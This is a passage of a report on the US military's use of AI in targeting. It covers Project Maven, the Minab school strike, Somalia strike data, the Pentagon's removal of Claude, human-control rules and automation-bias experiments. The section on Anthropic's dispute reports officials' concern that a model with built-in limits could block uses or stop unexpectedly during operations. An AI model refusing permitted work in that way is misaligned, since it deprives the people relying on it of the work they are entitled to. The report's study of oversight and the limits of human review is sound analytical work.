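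The Pentagon's own report has been almost complete for months. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3, according to Crust News (2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). There is no sign that the Pentagon had released it by early December 2026.

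### Whether a language model was involved

No public source shows that a language model made the error at Minab. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not connect Claude with the school. The figure itself is doubtful because it matches the approximate number of targets US forces struck that day, and the Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested hundreds.

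According to Defense One (2026), a programmer who works on Pentagon logistics said the department was relying more on a system built around Claude than it had a year earlier. Wider use is not evidence that Claude handled this target.

An ordinary search for IRGC facilities would have returned the site, so Maven could have recommended it without a language model. Even if Claude set up the search, the mistake would have come from the site's record.

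A language model might have mattered more as a missed opportunity. A model with access to public sources and an instruction to look for civilian use might have found the school. It could not have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected it to the tool that held the note. It is unknown whether anyone gave a model such a task before the strike.

Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. The record listed the school as an IRGC facility, so the person who approved the strike would have been deciding whether to attack an IRGC facility. A further approval at the end would have prevented the attack only if the person giving it had better information.

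### Central Command's changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

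The military has responded to an error that involved too much trust in AI partly by having AI do more of the checking. That is reasonable if the software examines the evidence independently. At Minab, a comparison with recent satellite images or an ordinary online map could have exposed the contradiction. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted automated checks of this kind.

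The software's benefit depends on whether analysts keep checking too. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts catch 60 of every 100 outdated records and the software catches 70. If both check every record and their mistakes are unrelated, 12 outdated records get through. If the analysts trust the software and stop checking, 30 do, which is still fewer than the 40 that analysts miss on their own but loses much of the possible gain. More than 12 could also get through if both relied on the same old image, because they would tend to miss the same records.

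A person has to examine the targets that the software flags as questionable. If it had flagged one in twenty of the first day's 1,000 targets, Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist would have had 50 sites to investigate. The published accounts of the changes do not mention restoring the civilian-harm team.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself, and officials say it does not select or remove targets independently. These limits prevent a software error from deleting a genuine military site or clearing a protected one for attack. But they also mean that an analyst who accepts a warning has to make sure the correction reaches the database. Otherwise the false record can reappear in the next search, much as the 2019 note failed to protect the school.

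Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, better software will help less than the Pentagon hopes, because there are too few experienced people to judge its warnings.

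### A detection at Barisha in 2019

An earlier case involved Maven's computer vision. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat and two friends were riding home from work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, and the people watching had missed the friends' vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack.

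The strike killed Barakat's two friends, and he lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after an NPR investigation. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book.

On this account, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test that measures missed and mislabelled objects. The fatal error was treating the people inside as a threat, which the published account attributes to the commander, not the software. But the detection brought the vehicle to the commander's attention, and without it the three men might have driven home unnoticed. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm if the ability to identify people doesn't improve with it.

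### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also asks whether civilian harm fell in Somalia after Maven arrived. Manson reports that the military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, after developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts.

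Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before December 2017 and the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
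| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The numbers are also small, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two periods about a quarter of the time.

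The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the earlier requirement of near certainty for strikes there, which could explain both the increase in strikes and the greater harm per strike. Maven may also have increased the number of strikes by finding more possible targets, and a comparison of deaths per strike would not capture that effect.

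The comparison therefore cannot establish that Maven caused the additional deaths. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version published by The Intercept, acknowledges other factors, although its title suggests a causal link. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outside researchers cannot separate them from the rest. The figures also cannot rule out that harm would have risen further without Maven. They do show that the programme's supporters cannot cite Somalia as evidence that Maven made strikes safer.

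All of this concerns computer vision that Maven used years before it had language models. The results provide little evidence about Claude, but they are relevant to a wider claim that AI protects civilians by making targeting more accurate.

### Palantir's case for civilian protection

Palantir now makes a version of that claim. On November 18, 2026, the day the Airwars analysis appeared, *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reported that the company was emphasising civilian protection. TIME linked this focus to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. Palantir says the functions it added to Maven after Minab can find reasons to disqualify a target and flag errors "that human review missed".

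The idea is plausible, and Minab offers some support for it. The signs of a school were in satellite images and public information, and software can compare thousands of records with such sources before a campaign begins. A staff with a few days to prepare and one civilian-harm specialist could not do this by hand. Maven's language models might help by reading local news or school websites, although it is unclear from the published accounts which kind of AI performs the new checks.

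But Minab also shows how easily officers can believe that software protects civilians when it does not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, yet it now offers software that looks for them. Customers need to know which deficiencies the software can find and who is responsible when it misses one.

The Pentagon could test, before another war, whether the new version of Maven helps analysts spot schools and clinics wrongly listed as military sites. One group of analysts could check old target files, some containing such errors, with Maven's help, while another checked the same files without it. The Pentagon could then compare how many protected sites each group found and how many valid military targets it wrongly questioned. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a test.

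## The removal of Claude from Maven

By the time Palantir made its case for civilian protection in November 2026, the Pentagon had replaced Claude, the language model Maven used at the start of the war with Iran, with models from other companies. It had ordered Claude out of its systems after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Because most of the rest of the platform stayed in place, the change is a natural experiment that offers some evidence of how much Maven depended on Claude. However, only officials and suppliers with a stake in the outcome have reported on it.

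### From sole supplier to security risk

Claude reached classified networks through Anthropic's November 2024 partnership with Palantir. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in a July 2025 contract, but the military still used Claude mainly through Palantir.

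The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic's two limits left a considerable grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately or have Claude block an application without warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, the final break began when Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and set a deadline of February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

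On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed in early March. According to CBS News, Amodei read it much more narrowly, telling customers that it affected only work directly linked to defence contracts. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by September 2 at the latest.

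The war with Iran began on February 28, one day after Hegseth's announcement. US forces therefore fought the first weeks of the war with a model he had just called a risk to national security. He probably accepted this because the military could not replace the model immediately. One defence official admitted that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

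### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged him in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

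On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

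The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, although Lin's ruling remained in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Since 2018 the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Even if Anthropic won, Claude might not return to Maven, because the Pentagon could still buy other models.

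The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. The later claim that replacing Claude caused no trouble need not contradict this warning, because the Pentagon had months to prepare the replacement, while staff would have no time to find another model if one stopped answering during an operation. The danger Hegseth described comes partly from depending on any single supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office oversees Maven, has called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one model could fall behind its competitors.

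### The move to other models

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on February 27, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. CSIS reports that Google and SpaceX, whose AI division xAI makes the Grok models, also agreed to supply classified networks.

Installing the models took longer than signing the agreements. In March, senior officials expected replacing Claude to take more than a month, and the department was starting to use OpenAI's services through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. The Marine Corps had already decided to use Maven without Claude, a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according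 to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was complete and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't say whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or requests. If the June report also applied to Maven, the platform probably changed models in early summer, but the Pentagon has published no date.

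The department stopped using Claude altogether by October 5, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That was about a month after the 180-day limit. The removal was late because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean account of the same report.

hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) reports that the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still in active use for data analysis the week before. That analysis belongs to the last 10 percent of Michael's count if it took place outside Maven, but if it took place inside, his "months ago" was wrong.

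Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither Sankar nor Michael appears to have said which models Maven now uses for particular tasks.

### What a new model requires

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that customers can use it with models from many suppliers. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. But in March Karp said that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" be integrated with other models in the future. At that time, Maven's users could not yet choose other models, although its design allowed for them. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant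 about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, expected that rebuilding around other models in the middle of a contract would be costly and damage the company's reputation for reliability.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". In the same article, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes inside the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Both may be right, because an engineer can direct requests to a different model by changing a setting, but the Pentagon must first approve that model for the network, and someone should then check that everything built around the old model still works with the new one.

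The table shows how the work is divided for one request, a search for protected sites within 500 metres of a fuel depot. It is based on Palantir's published design and Kahn's account, not on any record of what engineers did in Maven.

| Part of the platform | After a change of model | In the search for protected sites |
|---|---|---|
| Data and ontology | Stay the same | The depot's record and the no-strike list do not change |
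| Ordinary software | Stays the same | The same program measures the distances |
| Permissions and workflow | Stay the same | The officer can open the same files, and the same person approves the target |
| Security approval | Starts again | Reviewers examine the new model and the servers that run it |
| Tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does and what to enter | Need checking | The new model might enter 0.5, for half a kilometre, where the tool expects 500 metres |
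| Prompts, the standing instructions | Need checking and perhaps rewriting | An instruction that made Claude list every site might lead the new model to list only the nearest |
| Evaluation | Starts again | Testers repeat searches with known answers and count the missed sites |

The first three rows cover most of what makes the platform military. The no-strike list, the links between a depot and the reports about it, and the rule that a certain officer must approve a target all stay in place when the model is replaced. The later rows cover the work that determines whether the new model uses them correctly. Security approval can delay a launch, but a command can start using a model after only a few tests of its prompts, and users may not notice the difference for some time.

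Users also have to adjust to a new model. Each model fails in its own way, as Scientific American points out, and users learn by trial and error which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, is somewhat greater early in a change. Staff may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Experienced users who built the most elaborate workflows around the old model are the most exposed.

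Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude and its replacement each leave out a protected site in 30 of every 1,000 searches. After months of practice, staff know where Claude tends to fail and catch 20 of its 30 omissions. The new model fails on other kinds of search, and at first they catch only 5. The omissions that reach the commander rise from 10 to 25, even though the two models would score the same in a test. Comparing the models alone would not show this, so the Pentagon would have to test staff and model together.

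### What users are said to prefer

Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He concluded that the models had different strengths depending on the mission. This is the only public comparison of the models inside Maven, and it comes from the official who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. He gave no number of users, list of tasks or error rates, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a test.

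The preference may well be real. But language models improved quickly during 2026, and Michael was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with an unspecified version of Claude. If the classified networks had an older Claude, users were partly comparing an older model with a newer one. Their preference would then be weak evidence about the two companies, and even weaker evidence about whether the platform needs a particular model.

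Speed is also an incomplete measure. A quick answer is valuable when staff have half an hour to deal with a missile launcher, but a model can be quick because it reads fewer documents or spends less time checking its answer. Users see how long each answer takes but seldom see what it leaves out, so they could prefer a model that overlooks more clinics.

Earlier in 2026, Michael had stressed how hard it was to switch. In remarks quoted by CSIS, he said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and that he could not easily turn on other models because connecting them to classified systems takes so much work. Although he was satisfied by September, the difficulty suggests that models are not interchangeable. The move took several months even though Hegseth wanted it done quickly and the department had suppliers ready to help. The next change should be easier if several approved models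 already run on the same networks, as Michael intends.

### "Military-tuned" models

The summary of Vincent's September report refers to "military-tuned" frontier models, and its text refers to "government-tuned" ones on the GenAI.mil portal. Engineers usually use "tuning" to mean training a model further, which changes its weights, but in ordinary speech it can just mean adapting a product to its customers.

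The Pentagon's description of one of these products, ChatGPT Mil, fits the looser meaning better. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon called it "tailored to warfighter needs". The listed features were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with saved instructions. The model also had clearance to handle sensitive but unclassified data. A company can provide all of this without changing the model's weights. OpenAI may also have trained the model further, but the description is not evidence of that. It also doesn't cover the models in Maven, which run on different networks.

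Maven's models may have modified weights. Mathews reports that Anthropic worked directly with the Pentagon in 2025 on a version of Claude designed for the department, but does not explain how it differed from the commercial one. Stanley's plan to customise commercial models could also change their weights. If further training gave either the old or the new model a skill that Maven needs, then part of what made the platform military was in the weights, and the engineers who changed models had to replace that part too.

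### Why an uneventful change is hard to interpret

If Michael and Sankar are right, staff kept their searches, summaries and target boards when Claude was removed. That would support the view that much of what makes Maven a military system is its connections to data, tools and procedures.

An anonymous official quoted in Vincent's September report said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home, and blamed missing connections for the difference. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, use the model inside an inbox or reach it through an API, the interface by which other software calls a model. This is one person's estimate, and other staff have built agents on GenAI.mil, but it suggests that a strong model can be much less useful without access to the user's work.

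Operations may never have depended much on the language model, which would also explain an uneventful change. Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot that sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. If so, the Pentagon might have seen little disruption even without a replacement. Sankar's statement is equally consistent with a platform that can use many models and with one that barely needs any. The months of work on a replacement suggest that the department thought the model worth having, but they don't show how many decisions it influenced.

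Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also added checks to Maven after the Minab strike, and its user count doubled between January and September. Any change in the quality of the staff's work over those months could therefore have come from the new checks or the new users as easily as from the new model.

The change also involved only a narrow range of models. OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the leading developers, so their success would not mean that any model would work. In *WARBENCH*, small models that can run on a laptop scored far below the leading ones and broke the law of war much more often. A command that lost its connection to the main servers and had to use such a model would keep the ontology and the approval steps, but could get much worse answers.

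Maven's continued operation doesn't show that the new models are as reliable as Claude. A model that misses twice as many protected sites would still answer every request, and the target board would look the same. The Pentagon could test reliability by giving the new models requests that staff once put to Claude, with the same records and tools, and having analysts compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It wouldn't need to reinstall Claude if Maven's logs still contain Claude's answers and the data behind them.

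## Human control: the claims, the rules and the tests

Replacing Claude did not remove the people who approve targets. Whichever model Maven uses, officials and suppliers make much the same claim, that a human remains in control. This can mean that someone approves each strike, that someone checks what the model wrote, or only that someone will answer for the result. Approval does not ensure a check, because an officer can approve a strike in a few seconds without checking anything.

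### What the companies and the Pentagon promise

Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, gave the company's fullest public answer in a BBC interview during the Iran war, which MyJoyOnline republished. He said "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision", then added, "That's the current set-up." This describes only the last step of the process, under an arrangement that could change. When the BBC asked about the risk that commanders short of time might have their officers rubber-stamp Maven's output, Mosley replied that militaries set "the policy framework that determines who gets to make what decision", and that this wasn't Palantir's role.

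It is reasonable for a government, not a software company, to decide how its forces use weapons. But the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, when the BBC asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. Contracts may not settle responsibility in practice either. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's report that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. Bloomberg's sources added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

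The Department of War makes a broader promise about Agent Network, saying that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and ensures that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". The word "autonomously" still leaves room for an agent to propose a target that a commander then accepts. Commanders cannot literally be in charge of every decision, because the agents select which reports they see.

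Scale AI openly argues for less direct human control in its paper on agentic warfare. It describes people "in the loop" as approving every action, and wants to move commanders "on the loop", where they oversee the agents. Military writers usually use "on the loop" for a supervisor who can stop a machine that otherwise acts without approval. Scale also uses it for commanders who choose between whole courses of action, which is still approval but much less detailed. If a course of action includes forty strikes, the commander approves all forty at once, and whether anyone has examined each one depends only on the staff's procedures.

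Scale adds that systems may need "full autonomy for extended periods" where an enemy is jamming communications. It also says commanders need "justifiable confidence" in an agent's output before they approve an important plan, but that the standard measures of AI reliability are still immature. Scale's statement is more candid than the other companies', but the oversight it proposes depends on tests that developers have yet to perfect.

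The companies that make the models limit how they can be used. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on fully autonomous weapons, and its usage policy requires that people make targeting decisions. Neither rule prevents Claude from proposing a target for a person to approve. OpenAI said its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department relaxes its policy, the limit weakens without any change to the contract.

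In February 2025, Google removed from its principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It now promises "appropriate human oversight". Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful uses. None of the four companies has publicly promised that an officer will spend a minimum amount of time on a target or look at the evidence behind it.

| Promise | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
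|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Mosley for Palantir; the Department of War for Agent Network, in broader terms | How long the person has, what the person sees, and who chose the options |
| A person reviews each output | None of these companies in public; a Maven training manual of uncertain origin | Who counts as qualified, and whether the reviewer looks at the sources |
| The customer is responsible | Mosley for Palantir | Which official answers for a mistake, and whether users know what the software does not check |
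| The software logs actions | Palantir, in its product documentation | How long a command keeps the log, who reads it, and whether anyone outside can see it |

Investigators can use a log after a strike, but it protects people beforehand only if someone reads it in time. Customer responsibility has the same weakness. The promise to approve each strike is the only one of the four that US officials regularly make in public, and it is the easiest to keep without any real checking.

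### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on human control over weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), appears to be the latest public one. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

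The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets on its own. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need, and some defensive systems are exempt. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

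A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets that an operator has selected. It can find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets by priority and time the shot. These weapons don't need the senior review.

Maven also finds, identifies and prioritises targets, but the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive could therefore cover a ranking of targets in a missile battery's control system but not the same ranking on a screen at headquarters. A lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system once it sends orders to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The directive does not settle this, and the Pentagon has not publicly said how it classifies Maven.

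Even if the directive covered Maven, the senior review would probably not apply, because a person selects the targets. The directive's ordinary requirements would make more difference. Testers would have to test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and again after changes. The interface would have to make clear which actions the software performs and which the operator must take. Relevant staff would have to be able to understand and audit the data sources, so an officer who searched for clinics near a fuel depot could see how old the no-strike list was.

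The directive is also meant mainly to prevent a different kind of accident, "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, or causes unacceptable collateral damage. The typical case is a missile that locks on to the wrong vehicle. When a false record leads staff to attack a school in the belief that it is a military site, as at Minab, the weapon hits the building they chose. The definition might still cover such a strike, but rules for making a missile hit its intended target would not have corrected the record.

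In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, which the directive reproduces. They apply to all the department's AI, so they formally cover a language model that summarises intelligence as well as a drone. They require staff to exercise appropriate judgment, and systems to be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off. But they don't specify how an officer should check a summary, and they repeat the word "appropriate", which the directive has not clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

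CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the directive to software. It points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system does, yet people apply it only to drones and munitions. Software that chooses targets and directs several drones would make the lethal decision even though it carries no explosives. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

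The argument is sound for software of that kind, but the proposed definition would still leave out Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person intervenes before the strike. CSIS also says that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This wording is much broader and could include an agent that only summarises reports about a depot. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions. The broader one would cover the software that influences most strikes, but could also put thousands of ordinary office tools under rules for weapons.

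Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change, tighter definitions. It says officials and commentators routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare". Clearer terms would help, but decision-support software also needs its own rules, because a definition of autonomy does not address whether a summary is complete or whether anyone checked it.

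### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 left the directive in force but ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association, this order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order moved the limits on military AI from the suppliers' terms to the law and the department's own policy. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to take feasible precautions, but it does not set how long a review must last or specify how an officer should check a model's answer.

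The strategy also set a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and stated that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. That schedule leaves very little time for the approvals and tests that a change of model requires, and frequent changes would give users little chance to learn each model's typical errors.

On June 5 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that no company may disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that the ban applies even if the company has safety concerns.

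The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a narrower requirement that applies only to a "repeated pattern of conduct" conflicting with the memorandum's policy and allows waivers of up to a year.

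The rule against disabling systems addresses Hegseth's fear that a model might stop during an operation. But together these measures make the suppliers' limits a weak safeguard. If a company learned that staff were approving targets without reading the evidence, it could complain but couldn't withdraw the model on its own.

According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. That list does not include wrongly identified targets, so the memorandum may not make commanders' responsibility for strikes more explicit, though they already answer for their attacks under military law.

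Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new directive shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. The updated directive was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

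The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defense bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and military AI, a way to intervene in or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

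The records and the reports of near misses would be the most useful parts for Maven. Investigators usually learn about a wrong target only after a strike, but a near miss can reveal the same weakness without any deaths. For example, an analyst might notice at the last moment that a "barracks" is a clinic. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

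### A Maven training manual

The strictest rule on language models in Maven appears in what purports to be U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Maven Smart System (MSS) Specialist Course Manual* (2026). It prohibits using any model's output to support targeting, intelligence assessments or command decisions "without documented human review by a qualified analyst". Anyone building a tool to support targeting would need explicit written authorisation, after a review involving military lawyers. The manual also bans AI from acting without a human in the loop.

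The manual would be valuable evidence if authentic, but its origin is uncertain. The copy is on a private web host, and its pages are marked "draft" and "unofficial". It dates the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy to June 2024, while Directive 3000.09 gives June 2022. The tools it describes, including Logic and Agent Studio, match those that CSIS found in unpublished Maven documentation, but a writer could have learned about their commercial versions from Palantir's website. Unless the Army confirms that the manual is authentic, it is not evidence of a rule in force.

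The manual says that agents on the platform need a user's confirmation before they change data, and it tells builders not to disable this requirement. Builders apparently can disable it, since the instruction would otherwise be unnecessary, and according to Palantir's commercial documentation, they can choose whether an edit needs confirmation. A rule like this works only if everyone who builds an agent follows it. Documented review could also become a formality, because the manual's main warning sets no minimum time for it and doesn't require the analyst to open the original reports.

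### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can test whether a reviewer catches a model's mistakes. The largest experiment in a military setting is by Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from an AI or human aid, and could then change their answer.

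People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected how much they relied on it.

This pattern is worrying for a platform that has gained tens of thousands of users in a year, because a short course may lead officers who distrust the software to trust it too readily. But the participants were members of the public, and an experienced imagery analyst who knows what a launcher looks like might resist bad advice much better. The task was also simpler than checking a target folder, which can contain dozens of documents.

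*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 participants briefly saw aerial images, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

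The participants had seen the images only for a moment and had little else to rely on when the robot contradicted them. An analyst can usually replay a drone video, so the result applies best to dynamic targeting, in which an officer may have a few minutes and a poor view of the vehicle. The result also shows that a person who makes the final decision can do worse with advice than without it.

A medical trial comes closer to the way staff use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors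 scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the other half.

The doctors were working in their own field and reading fluent text, much like intelligence officers with a model's summary, and their training did not fully protect them from bad advice. But the sample was small, and the trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not establish whether the doctors would have done better without a model.

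All three experiments tested wrong answers, but the most common failure in *MA-Bench* was omission. An experiment on omissions would remove a crucial fact from a summary and count how many officers went back to the reports and found it.

### Measures that helped

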